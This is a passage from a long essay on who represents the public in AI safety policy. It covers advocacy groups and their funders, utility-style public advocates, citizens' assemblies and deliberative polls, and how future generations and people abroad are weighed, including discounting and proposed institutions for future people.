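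Saward thinks a claim can silence the people it describes. A legislator who has heard from Encode may feel she has heard from young people and invite no others. But a claim also gives young people something to dispute, and any of them can reply that Encode has no right to tell legislators what they want. In *Making Representations*, he says that a claim gains some democratic legitimacy if the appropriate constituency accepts it under certain conditions. For Encode, that constituency is presumably young people, not the committee. Most of them have probably never heard the claim, so their silence doesn't show that they accept it.

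Montanaro, in *Who Elected Oxfam?*, separates the people a group claims to represent from the people who can authorise it and hold it to account. In a union, these are mostly the same people. A safety charity may claim to speak for everyone alive while answering only to its donors, and Montanaro warns that it may then come to feel more duty to them. In her view, such a group may still do people good, though not in a recognisably democratic way, and it contributes most when it speaks for people with little political influence. By that standard, a group that speaks for job applicants rejected by software has a stronger case than one that speaks for people whom legislators already consult.

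A group can use a poll to check its claim to speak for the public, but it also writes the questions. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* describes a survey of 1,022 voters about the proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, opposed the freeze. Of the voters surveyed, 59 per cent opposed putting the freeze in the budget bill. When a question mentioned that a ban on state rules could weaken protections for children, 70 per cent said Congress should not impose one. The 59 per cent figure is the safer guide to what voters thought before anyone gave them a reason to oppose the freeze.

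### Members and money

The groups active on AI differ greatly in how many members they have and who pays for them.

| Organisation | Main concern | Members | Main sources of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFL-CIO | Jobs and working conditions | Unions with almost 15 million workers | Dues |
| Consumer Reports | Safe products, fair treatment of customers | Several million | Subscriptions and donations |
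| BEUC | European consumers | More than 40 national consumer organisations | Membership fees and EU grants |
| American Civil Liberties Union | Civil liberties, discrimination | More than a million | Members, other donors, foundations |
| Electronic Privacy Information Center | Privacy | No mass membership | Foundations, donations, money from court settlements |
| Encode | Young people and AI safety | A network of young volunteers | Foundations and individual donors |
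| Center for AI Safety | Catastrophic risk | None | Philanthropic grants |
| Future of Life Institute | Catastrophic risk | None | Mainly one gift of cryptocurrency in 2021, worth about $665 million |

Most organisations with many members offer them something besides lobbying, such as wage bargaining or product tests. An organisation devoted to catastrophic risk has no comparable service to offer, so it depends on people who will give without getting anything in return.

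Critics say that much safety advocacy represents a few rich people. The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2023 Politico reported that Coefficient Giving, under its earlier name, was funding fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices, through another organisation. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, which is a main donor to Public First. A critic can therefore argue that the same few people fund the warnings about AI, own part of a leading developer, and might gain if strict rules burdened that developer's rivals.

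Defenders reply, in line with Walker's findings, that diffuse interests have always needed patrons. Groups concerned with discrimination and jobs rely on patrons too. In October 2025 ten foundations, including MacArthur and Ford, promised $500 million over five years for work on AI that serves people's interests. The defenders' reply is a good answer to the claim that outside money discredits a cause, but a weaker answer to the complaint about concentrated funding, because a group with one large donor is in a different position from a group with twenty.

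Suppose a charity spends $10 million a year. If the money comes from 200,000 members who pay $50 each, the charity loses only $50 when one leaves in anger. If a single donor provides $8 million, the charity would lose most of its staff if that donor left. The donor doesn't have to give instructions, because the director already knows which disagreements could end the funding. A huge endowment removes this pressure, but then neither donors nor the public can stop the group by withdrawing money.

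American charities must publish their accounts but generally don't have to name their donors in them. The names would help show whether a group is independent, but its conduct is better evidence. If a group campaigns for an audit that its main donor's company would have to pay for, or publicly criticises that company, it is probably not just following the donor's interests.

### Where the groups disagree

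The groups also disagree about which dangers matter most. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two other researchers replied that the letter focused on hypothetical risks and ignored harmful things AI companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking data. Many safety advocates answer that a catastrophe could be irreversible, so governments must act before there are victims.

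Fabrizio Gilardi and Emma Hoes tested whether talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms. In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025, they showed some participants headlines about AI destroying humanity. Those participants then worried more about catastrophe but no less about bias or misinformation, and immediate harms remained the greater worry overall. In a Swiss survey of 734 people, 63 per cent were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable, and 50 per cent were that concerned about biased or unfair decisions (EPFL AI Center, *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

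Members of the public can worry about both losing control of AI and discrimination, but legislators and drafters have to choose what to require. In the EU's Code of Practice, safety organisations got a firm duty to assess the risk of losing control of a model, while rights organisations got no equally firm duty on discrimination. A developer facing a coalition of the two could try to split it by offering one side what it wants. Few of the people these groups speak for would know about the offer.

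### An employees' letter and a set of subpoenas

AI companies' own employees sometimes act as public critics. In February 2026 the American defence department was pressing Anthropic to drop limits on military use of its models, and Anthropic had refused. That month several hundred employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter called *We Will Not Be Divided*. The letter asked the leaders of both companies to join Anthropic in refusing to let the department use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight.

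The signatories had no mandate from the public, but they knew their companies better than almost any charity or regulator. They were also asking for something that could lose their employers a contract, which makes the request more credible than one that would have made them richer. Some signed anonymously, which protected their jobs but prevented outsiders from questioning them or judging their motives.

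Outside critics can come under pressure too. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents) to at least seven non-profit organisations that had criticised it. Elon Musk was suing the company over its plan to restructure, and OpenAI suspected him of backing some of its critics. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, said in October that a sheriff's deputy had served him with a subpoena at home one evening in August, while his three-person organisation was working on SB 53. He said OpenAI wanted his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. He also said that Musk did not fund Encode, and accused the company of using the lawsuit to intimidate opponents of its lobbying. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, said OpenAI had also asked which journalists and congressional offices his group had spoken to about the restructuring.

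OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered that Encode had chosen to enter the case by filing a brief in support of Musk. He called subpoenas a normal part of litigation and said it was fair to ask who was paying a group that had taken a competitor's side. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, said publicly that he was uncomfortable with what the company had done.

Kwon's account explains why OpenAI asked about Musk's money, but it explains much less well why the company wanted a list of journalists or documents about a state safety bill. Calvin could not prove what OpenAI intended. Whatever the motive, the burden was unequal, because a large company can pay lawyers to demand documents far more easily than three people can find time to answer. OpenAI's question about funding was still reasonable. Groups that publish their donors' names in advance give a company less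 reason to seek those names through a court.

### Public advocates in utility regulation

American states have long paid people to oppose a well-funded industry. An electricity company with a local monopoly needs a state commission's approval to raise prices. It files its costs and the profit it wants, and the commission holds a hearing similar to a trial. Most states have an office that represents customers in these hearings, usually with its own lawyers and economists. The office can demand the company's records, cross-examine its witnesses, call its own experts, and appeal to a court if it loses.

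Suppose shareholders have $4 billion invested in an electricity company that serves 2 million households. If the advocate persuades the commission to cut the permitted return from 10 to 9.5 per cent, customers save $20 million a year. Each household saves only $10 a year, too little to justify hiring a lawyer, but an office that spent $1 million on the case would save them far more than it spent.

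Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller compared states over several decades in *The Impact of Consumer Advocates on Regulatory Policy in the Electric Utility Sector* (2014) and linked consumer advocates to lower permitted profits and lower household prices. The comparison cannot fully separate the effect of the advocates' work from the effect of the politics that led states to appoint them. Many states set up consumer advocates' offices in the 1970s and 1980s, when rising energy prices had angered voters, and those voters would also have made commissioners stricter.

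Stephen Littlechild (2009) examined Florida, where the public advocate often settled directly with utilities instead of arguing the case to the end. Customers got large price cuts, and the companies got more freedom in their accounting and a chance to keep some of what they saved. This is evidence that a professional advocate can bargain well for people who don't take part in the negotiations. Customers could also judge the advocate's work by looking at their bills.

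The same record shows that an advocate who wins by cutting profits may also discourage the spending that prevents a blackout. Households want cheap electricity this year, but they also want power lines that will survive a storm in ten years. California law at least requires the state's Public Advocates Office to seek the lowest rates consistent with reliable and safe service, rather than low prices alone.

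### What a public advocate for AI would need

A similar office for AI would face this conflict in a sharper form. If the law told it to represent consumers, it might reasonably ask for cheaper and earlier products. If the law told it to represent people whom a failure could injure, it might ask for delay. The legislature would have to choose, or say how the office should weigh the two. An advocate would also need several other things:

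- **A hearing to take part in.** American AI safety laws have no equivalent of the electricity company's request for a price rise. In notice and comment, the office could write to the agency just as anyone else can. The July federal bill could give it more power by requiring the new Under Secretary to answer its objections before approving a developer's chosen verifier.
- **Confidential documents.** In Illinois, the public will see only a summary and a redacted audit report. An advocate who could read the full text under a duty of secrecy could challenge an exaggerated cost estimate or an audit that tested the wrong thing.
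- **Engineers of its own.** Without them, it would depend on companies to explain the documents.
- **Money and a boss that industry cannot easily influence.** A levy of 0.05 per cent on five developers with $10 billion in revenue each would raise $25 million a year. A fixed term would help too, since a governor who wants a data centre could otherwise dismiss an awkward advocate.

Even a well-equipped office would struggle to show results, because nobody can point to an AI accident that did not happen in the way an electricity customer can compare two bills. The public would have to judge the office by intermediate achievements, such as faults it found before a release or estimates it proved wrong.

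California also pays private groups that make a substantial contribution to a utility decision. This is cheaper than a permanent office and lets several groups argue for different parts of the public. A similar scheme for AI rules could pay a nurses' association to turn members' accounts of missed drug interactions into evidence an agency can use. But groups must usually do the work before they are paid, so the scheme suits organisations that already have money.

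### Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls

Advocacy groups and public advocates have to guess what the public would want if it had time to study an AI rule. The organisers of a citizens' assembly can ask people who have had that time. The most recent assembly to touch on AI ended in November 2026. About 150 randomly selected people from all 27 EU countries met three times and gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on democracy, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*. AI was one of many subjects, and the Commission promised that the recommendations would "inform its work", which commits it to very little.

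California ran a larger exercise on AI in 2026. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026) presents it as deliberative democracy, unlike a poll or town hall, and describes an earlier pilot with people affected by the Los Angeles fires, which led to 19 recommendations. The AI exercise let anyone go online, describe how AI affected their work and say what the government should do. Organisers then planned to choose people by lottery for small online discussions, only from those who had signed up and expressed interest (California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you*).

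Engaged California's *What we heard* reports that more than 2,700 people took part, or about one Californian in 14,000. Because they volunteered, they were more like people who send written comments than like a random sample, although discussion may have helped them understand one another. An executive order of May 2026 gives the exercise a link to government that most assemblies lack, by directing state agencies to use its findings "to the extent practicable". That wording lets an agency decline, and the order requires no change to any particular rule. Newsom, who signed the order, leaves office in January 2027.

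An assembly in French-speaking Switzerland came closer to a true lottery. The AI centre of EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, ran it with the University of Geneva in November 2025. The federal statistics office supplied 7,000 random addresses. Everyone contacted received a questionnaire and could volunteer for four days of meetings. The organisers then drew 40 of the volunteers, adjusting each person's chances so that the group would resemble the population.

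| Stage | People | With university-level education | Well to the political right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered the questionnaire | 734 | 44.0% | 11.2% |
| Willing and available | 177 | 49.2% | 6.8% |
| Took part | 40 | 37.5% | 8.1% |

Only 177 of the 7,000 people invited volunteered. The adjustment corrected part of the imbalance among them, but it could not correct for traits that nobody measured. The sample was also very small, and even a perfectly random sample of 40 people has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

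Over two weekends, the members heard from experts and two members of parliament, grouped their concerns, and drafted, amended and voted on proposals. Their 20 proposals included a federal AI office, a tax or levy on providers that cause lasting job losses, a label for work made by humans, and an independent body to audit ethical practice. None of the proposals dealt directly with losing control of a powerful system, which most people in the earlier survey had said worried them, though the members asked in the preamble for limits on AI systems' autonomous decisions.

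The members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. But the EPFL AI Center's professor introduced the subject, the centre's budget paid part of the cost, and one proposal asked for lasting public funding of AI research, with EPFL among the examples. Members also left with a better opinion of AI. This doesn't prove that the organisers steered them, since universities were already the most trusted institution in the survey and learning about a technology can reasonably make people less afraid of it. Still, the result would be easier to believe if the organiser had nothing to gain. The centre calls the proposals "a working basis" for later debate, and no authority had promised to answer them.

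A deliberative poll measures the effect of discussion more precisely. Researchers survey a sample, give its members briefing papers, moderated small-group discussions and a chance to question experts, and then survey them again. A control group answers the surveys without deliberating, so researchers can tell whether the event or something in the news changed people's opinions. In *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab describes the poll it held on Colorado's AI Act in October 2025. The poll had 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. Participants discussed the questions that had divided Colorado's lobbyists, including how to share legal responsibility between developers and deployers.

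Colorado's private working group began meeting that month, so the poll was well timed. But it had no formal place in the group's talks, and the law that emerged in 2026 matches the group's bargain. In December 2025, two members of Congress attended a symposium on public attitudes to AI that the Hoover Institution held with the Stanford lab and Pepperdine University. Such meetings may influence people later, but politicians can still choose the findings they like.

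### Who asks the question

Malkin and Alnemr report in *Big tech driven deliberative projects* that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all commissioned deliberative projects. A Meta executive quoted by Stanford said that the Stanford lab's forum with several AI companies would help them make products that respond to public opinion. A company can act on such advice faster than a legislature can, but it can also choose to ask how an AI agent should behave and never ask whether an outside auditor should be able to delay the agent's release.

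A citizens' jury organised by a group with ties to industry doesn't always reach the conclusions that industry might like. IPPOSI, a platform that brings together Irish patients' organisations, scientists and industry, organised a jury of 24 people on AI in healthcare. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) reports that the jury called for strong legislation. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes avoiding such ties through an assembly that represents the whole world and is independent of both frontier developers and national governments. This assembly would be harder to accuse of bias than a company's forum, but it would need governments to enforce its decisions, and holding it would not mean that they had agreed to be bound by them.

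Time is another obstacle, since few people can give up four days for every new rule. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Prabhu (2026) tested a system in which AI agents deliberate on people's behalf. The 746 participants liked it better than sending their views to a single AI model, though most preferred to take part themselves. The agents closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct participation. If people had rated the single model 5 and direct participation 7, for instance, the agents would have scored about 6.4.

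The experiments also showed that an agent had more influence when its owner told it to be wordier or less cooperative. Someone who knew this could use it to get more than an equal say, much as a company with a good lawyer does in written comments.

### Whether an assembly can speak for people who did not attend

In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to giving assemblies the power to decide, because their members are not answerable to other citizens, who did not choose them and cannot remove them. This problem becomes more serious when deliberation works well, because members' views can move away from the public's. Suppose 40 per cent of the public wants mandatory audits, and 65 per cent of an assembly wants them after four days of hearings. A legislator who follows the assembly overrules most voters because of arguments they have never heard. *The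 Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* accepts that people outside an assembly may not feel represented by members who have changed their minds.

It replies that the result shows what the whole public would think under good conditions, and that organisers draw the sample from a public that includes everyone. This is a fair defence of an assembly as a source of evidence, and it gives a legislator a reason to take the 65 per cent seriously and to explain to voters what changed the members' minds. But it does not show that the other voters have consented, just as a good election forecast could not replace the vote. The reply also depends on the conditions being good, which is hard for outsiders to judge when one institution chooses both the experts and the question.

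Ireland has dealt with the objection by putting some assembly recommendations to a national vote. Voters approved same-sex marriage in 2015 and the repeal of a constitutional ban on abortion in 2018, both after randomly selected citizens had recommended the change. In March 2024 they rejected two amendments on family and care that were also based on an assembly's recommendations, though the government had changed the wording. An Irish parliamentary committee has since asked for an assembly on AI (Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics*), and a University of Edinburgh report recommends a permanent one in Britain.

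A referendum on each AI safety rule would be impractical, but a legislature could promise to answer every recommendation from a citizens' assembly in writing within, say, six months. It could then call the assembly's members back to say whether the answer addressed their reasons. Voters would know which politician to blame for the decision, which they don't when an assembly's report goes unanswered.

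## Future people and others without a vote

People who will be born in 2080 cannot vote against today's legislators, as current voters can if they dislike how a legislature responds to a citizens' assembly. Yet today's AI safety rules may affect how those people live, or whether anyone is born then at all.

Future people are in a weaker position than the diffuse public that Olson described. A patient whom an AI system might injure could in principle give her 3.3 cents to a campaign, write a comment or threaten to vote against the governor. Future people can do none of this while the decision is open. They cannot refuse a bargain, so nobody has to offer them better terms. They also cannot organise in time to worry today's officials, which was the restraint Truman relied on. If a charity misstates what future people want, they cannot correct it.

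### When government counts only the living

In the earlier stringency example, unorganised people still had some influence because politicians cared about voters' welfare. Suppose now that a share f of the benefit from audits goes to future people and the government counts only people alive today. If only developers are organised, it maximises

a(1 − f)(8s) − (1 + a)(4s²)

and the outcome is

s = a(1 − f)/(1 + a)

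With a = 1 and f = 0.5, the rule's strictness is 0.25, a quarter of what it should be. The table gives the results in billions of dollars.

| Who is organised | Stringency (s) | Benefit to living people | Benefit to future people | Developers' cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only developers | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| Everyone alive | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Nobody needs to be, because government counts everyone equally | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

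The result for "everyone alive" is a problem for pluralists. Organising all living people produced the right rule when they were the only beneficiaries, but here it produces a rule half as strict as it should be, however much politicians care about voters.

Most people care about their descendants, so the assumption that government ignores future people is too harsh. If living people valued future people's benefits half as much as their own, the rule in the first row would rise from 0.25 to 0.375. But Thompson (2010), in *Representing Future Generations*, argues that people's ties to their descendants weaken with each generation, while some policies have their largest effects after a century or more. He calls democracy's bias towards the present "presentism" and thinks interest-group pluralism inevitably has it, because it adds up the demands of existing citizens. Short terms of office make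 the bias worse. Still, the alternatives to democracy may be no better. The Blog of the APA's *Democracy and Future Generations* (2025) notes that democracies provide better for future generations than autocracies do in forest preservation, public finances and early education.

### Whether later people can be wronged

An act today can violate the rights of people who are not yet born, as setting a bomb with a 100-year timer would. They have no rights now, but they will have rights once they are born, and the act can violate those rights then.

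Derek Parfit's non-identity problem, set out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), makes it harder to say that lax AI rules harm future people. If your parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. A major AI law affects which companies grow, where people work and whom they meet, so after a century or two most people alive may owe their existence to it. Suppose a legislature chooses lax rules, and people in 2200 have worse lives than people would have had under strict rules. If their lives are still worth living, they cannot say the lax rules made them worse off, because under strict rules other people would have been born instead.

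Most philosophers think this does not excuse the legislature. One reply is that the duty is owed to whoever turns out to exist, just as a law on safe playgrounds protects whichever children use them. Parfit himself thought that if the same number of people would live either way, the outcome in which people have worse lives is worse, even if it is worse for nobody in particular. Thompson concludes that, on this kind of view, a spokesman for the far future defends a value, such as human flourishing, and, unlike a legislator, has no identifiable constituents.

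Extinction raises a further question, because it would leave no later people to be badly off. The philosopher Jan Narveson held that morality favours making people happy but is neutral about creating happy people. On that view, preventing someone's existence wrongs nobody, and the case against extinction rests on the people it would kill and what they care about. Parfit disagreed. He compared peace, a war that killed 99 per cent of humanity, and a war that killed everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because civilisation might last for a very long time if some people survived.

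Suppose an audit law lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 10,000. With eight billion people alive, it saves 800,000 of them on average. If a trillion more people would otherwise live later, and each counts equally, the law also makes possible 100 million future lives on average. A legislator would not need to count those future lives to support ordinary audits, but might need to count them to justify delaying a useful technology for ten years. However, Thompson points out that a principle of maximising total welfare, which counts possible lives in this way, would also favour an ever larger population, even if that growth greatly lowered each person's quality of life.

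### Who could speak for them

Thompson's own proposal requires less knowledge of what future people want. He wants present citizens and officials to act as trustees of the democratic process, leaving later citizens at least as much ability to make collective decisions as people have now. A trustee could apply this standard to AI without guessing whether people in 2150 will want AI teachers. The trustee would object to anything a later legislature could not undo, such as giving an AI system control of an army with no way to take it back.

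This is the most workable account of the job, but it does not cover harms that leave democracy intact. It also assumes that there will be future citizens, so it leaves open how much present people should give up to ensure that there are.

Anyone with a broad mandate to speak for future people could attribute almost any preference to them, because they cannot answer. A safety charity might tell a committee that future people want AI development to pause, because extinction would prevent them from ever existing. A developer might reply that they want it to speed up, because delay postpones cures for their diseases. In *Enfranchising the future*, Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey relay the philosopher Anja Karnein's warning that spokesmen may find it convenient to use future generations to advance their own agenda. Future people will also disagree with one another, so even an honest spokesman has to choose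 whose preferences to represent.

Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey describe three ways in which someone might still represent future people without their consent:

- **An audience accepts the claim.** In 1993, the Supreme Court of the Philippines let a group of children sue over logging licences on behalf of "succeeding generations".
- **The representative shares their interests.** Young people will live with more of AI's long-term effects than old people will. But they may still prefer policies that pay off within their own lifetimes.
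- **The representative is likely to act as they would.** An independent expert body might qualify, if its members really are independent.

None of these lets future people correct a mistake, so claims about what they want have to be judged more by their content. Thompson thinks it safe to assume that nobody will want toxic chemicals or chronic disease. The claim that future people want to survive is similarly credible, but the claim that they would want audits every year instead of every two is mostly the speaker's own opinion.

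Formal representation may also be more than future people need. *Future generations in democracy* argues that it has democratic costs, including a loss of political equality, and that ordinary institutions could consider future people's interests instead. This avoids relying on a spokesman with doubtful authority, but it leaves officials free to overlook those interests.

### How discounting sets their weight

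Officials who do consider future people have to decide how much a distant harm counts. American agencies usually discount it. A harm H that happens in t years counts today as

H/(1 + r)ᵗ

where r is the yearly discount rate. The table applies this to a harm of $1 trillion. The last column gives the value today of a rule that makes the harm in 100 years less likely by 5 percentage points.

| Discount rate | Harm in 10 years | Harm in 100 years | Value of the rule |
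|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | $508 billion | $1.2 billion | $58 million |
| 3% | $744 billion | $52 billion | $2.6 billion |
| 2% | $820 billion | $138 billion | $6.9 billion |

If the rule cost $5 billion, it would pass only at a discount rate of 2 per cent. The choice of rate matters much less for a harm in 10 years. People who expect an AI catastrophe soon can therefore make much of their case at any of these rates. Lasting damage to later generations adds to that case, but how much it adds depends largely on the rate.

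Economists often break the rate down with a formula associated with Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

The discount rate is δ + ηg, where δ is the discount applied only because something happens later, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If δ = 0, η = 1 and consumption grows by 2 per cent a year, the rate is 2 per cent. Many philosophers think δ should be zero, since a person's date of birth does not make her pain matter less. Discounting for growth is easier to defend, but it depends on later people being richer. If a catastrophe made consumption shrink by 1 per cent a year, then with the same δ and η the rate would be −1 per cent, and later losses would count for more than present ones.

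The 7 per cent rate comes from the return on private investment. In principle, a government could invest $1.2 billion at 7 per cent and give the victims about $1 trillion in 100 years. This would justify the high rate only if someone planned to set up the fund and the victims survived the disaster to receive the money.

American guidance on the discount rate has changed twice since 2023. That year the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which guides federal agencies on regulation, lowered the rate to 2 per cent, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4*. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell notes that the rate was gradually lower for more distant effects, reaching 1.1 per cent for those in 2164 to 2172. One reason to use a falling rate is uncertainty about the right one. If it is equally likely to be 1 or 7 per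 cent, a $1 trillion harm in 100 years has an average present value of about $185 billion, the same as at a known rate of 1.7 per cent.

In January 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to revoke this guidance and restore the 2003 version, which prescribes discount rates of 3 and 7 per cent. *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, by the environmental advocacy group EDGI, quotes the order and mentions a legal objection to it under the Regulatory Right-to-Know Act. Agencies following the restored version calculate a rule's value at both rates, and may add a lower positive rate if the rule has important effects on later generations. The other rates that OMB (2026) published in March do not apply to regulatory analysis.

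Experts disagree about which version was better. EDGI says economists and philosophers widely back 2 per cent. *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4*, written by one of the nine reviewers of the 2023 proposal, says most of the nine thought the new approach to discounting was ill-advised.

The guidance covers federal agencies, so it does not bind California or Illinois. It could matter for AI if the July federal bill passed, because that bill compares a model's expected benefits with its catastrophic risk. A developer whose model brought quick profits and distant dangers would pass that comparison more easily at a discount rate of 7 per cent than at 2 per cent.

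### Institutions for future generations

Several governments have given an office or committee the job of looking after future people. International bodies have mostly made commitments.

| Institution | Power | Record | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's Commission for Future Generations | Could demand information and seek time to give an opinion on a bill | Advised parliament on many subjects | Active from 2001 to 2006; parliament never replaced its first commissioner |
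| Hungary's ombudsman for future generations | Could investigate complaints, join lawsuits and press for a halt to harmful projects | Mostly environmental disputes | Independent from 2008 until 2012, then a deputy to the general ombudsman |
| Future Generations Commissioner for Wales | Can review public bodies, which must take reasonable steps to follow recommendations or justify not doing so | Opposed a motorway that the government cancelled in 2019 | In office since 2016 |
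| Finland's Committee for the Future | Members of parliament who study long-term issues but do not normally handle bills | Answers the government's report on the future and studies new technology | Working since 1993 |
| UN Declaration on Future Generations | Not binding | Governments adopted it in 2024 | Too early to judge |
| EU Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness | Checks, an index and a voluntary pledge | The Commission adopted it in March 2026 | Too early to judge |

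John and MacAskill, in *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, conclude from the offices in Israel and Hungary that bodies with vetoes or similarly decisive powers are currently too partisan to survive an election cycle. Neither office could veto a law, so even a power to delay may be enough to provoke opposition. But two cases are weak evidence, and Hungary's new government merged other specialised ombudsmen at the same time, so it may not have singled out this one.

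Survival is also a poor measure of success, because a government has little reason to abolish an office that never obstructs it. The Welsh commissioner is the best evidence that a body without a veto can survive and still influence a government. But the Welsh government cited both cost and the environment when it cancelled the motorway, so the commissioner may have made little difference.

The EU's work on fairness between generations is broad but not powerful. Calea Europeană's *Prima strategie a UE privind echitatea intergenerațională* lists AI among the challenges considered in the EU's first strategy on intergenerational fairness. It also lists a "youth check" on policies and a progress report due in early 2028. In October 2026 the European Economic and Social Committee called for fairness between generations to become a measurable principle in all EU policies, in *Measuring and embedding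 intergenerational fairness in EU policymaking* (2026). The Joint Research Centre's *New JRC tool tracks European policies for the well-being of future generations* (2026) presents the Commission's index, which is a step in that direction.

A promise to future generations can easily turn into services for people already alive, as the EU's pledge on intergenerational fairness shows. The Brussels Times' *EU launches new pledge to address intergenerational fairness, future inequality* (2026) gives better access to sport and "inclusive mobility" as examples of what the pledge encourages. These may be good policies, but a town could honour the pledge without doing anything about catastrophic AI risk.

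### Proposals for stronger institutions

John and MacAskill propose four reforms. They think governments could adopt the first three now, while the fourth is speculative:

1. **Research institutes inside government** would report on long-term trends and the likely effects of policy. Their main precedent is the Office of Technology Assessment, which produced 750 studies for Congress before closing in 1995. In a 1990 study, 91 per cent of congressional staff found its reports useful or very useful.
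2. **Futures assemblies** would be permanent citizens' assemblies of 50 to 250 people, with a mandate to advise on behalf of future generations. Members would serve for about two years on a high salary.
3. **Posterity impact statements** would describe a bill's long-term effects and how its sponsors planned to reduce any harm.
4. **A second house of parliament** would represent only future people. Its members, drawn mostly by lottery, would have to approve every law. Decades later, their pensions would depend on how well their decisions had turned out.

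The pension scheme is a clever way to hold members accountable to the future people they claim to represent, because those people could later judge them and cut their pensions. It would work worst for the risk of extinction, since there might be nobody left to judge the members.

Thompson objects to reserving seats for future people within an ordinary legislature. Nobody can say how many seats would be fair, and someone alive today would still have to choose who fills them. One scheme he discusses would give members of environmental groups an extra vote, which breaks the rule of equal votes. He prefers independent commissions and citizens' assemblies. A separate house chosen by lottery would avoid the extra votes, but it could still block any law and so override the choices of living voters.

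Critics of impact statements worry more about misuse. *Evaluation of Longtermist Institutional Reform*, an online essay and discussion, compares the statements with environmental reviews, which opponents can use to hold up a project in court. A developer could likewise use a posterity statement to delay an audit law, by demanding an estimate of every cure that slower AI research might postpone. The essay suggests having one agency enforce the statements, with a head whom the government could dismiss for unreasonable decisions.

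The essay also objects that John and MacAskill treat reliance on past experience as a bias when it is a reasonable political outlook. In the 1970s, many experts expected oil production to peak by the 1990s, and a government institute for the future would probably have advised stockpiling expensive oil. A reader replied that a similar example, about overpopulation, relied on hindsight, because people had good reason to expect a famine before new varieties of wheat and rice prevented it. The disagreement matters for AI because no one has experience with systems more capable than people, so the past gives little guidance. But the mistaken oil forecast is a good reason not to give one institute's predictions the force of law.

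Another objection is that such institutions are unnecessary if voters care about the future and unattainable if they don't. *Representing future generations in the political process* replies that the same argument would have counted against giving women the vote. The comparison shows that the objection rules out too much, but it also reveals a weakness in the reforms. Once women could vote, they could defend that right at the next election, whereas an office for future people creates no new voters to protect it.

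### What AI safety rules say about future people

The main AI safety rules protect future people almost entirely as a side effect of protecting the living.

The EU's AI Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, but none of its operative articles gives future generations rights or a representative. A recital in its non-binding introduction mentions monitoring AI's long-term effects on individuals, society and democracy. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which the Act cites, refers in its preamble to duties towards future generations, but this creates no specific duty for AI developers.

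The Code of Practice comes closer in effect. Signatories must always assess the risk of losing control of a model, which would threaten later generations at least as much as this one. The code also lists harm that is difficult or impossible to reverse as a feature that can make a risk systemic. A Thompson-style trustee would care about such harm, but nobody has the job of arguing the point for people not yet born.

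Under California's SB 53, a risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. An accident that killed 60 people and one that ended humanity would both qualify, and the law attaches no extra duty to the second. Because the definition covers only single incidents, it also leaves out slow changes, such as a gradual, irreversible transfer of government decisions to AI systems.

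Living people and future people both gain from preventing a sudden catastrophe, so these rules may do a lot to protect people who had no part in the bargaining. The protection is weakest where living people would have to make sacrifices now for a benefit that arrives after they die.

### People abroad and the UN's AI bodies

People in other countries also have no vote on American or European AI rules, but they can organise, speak for themselves and contradict anyone who misrepresents them. Their exclusion is therefore a political choice, unlike that of future people.

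The political theorist Robert Goodin (2007) argued that everyone whose interests a decision may affect should have a say in it. By this principle, a patient in Kenya whose doctor relies on a Californian model would have a claim to a say in SB 53. Goodin saw that nobody can know whom a decision will affect until the options are clear, and concluded that the principle would give nearly everyone a say in nearly everything. A rival view gives a say only to people whom a law binds. This is far more practical, but it excludes the patient, since SB 53 binds developers and Californian officials.

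The United Nations gives people abroad a limited chance to be heard on AI. The General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI for three years from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. The members come from many regions but serve in a personal capacity, so an Ethiopian member does not represent Ethiopia. Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel.

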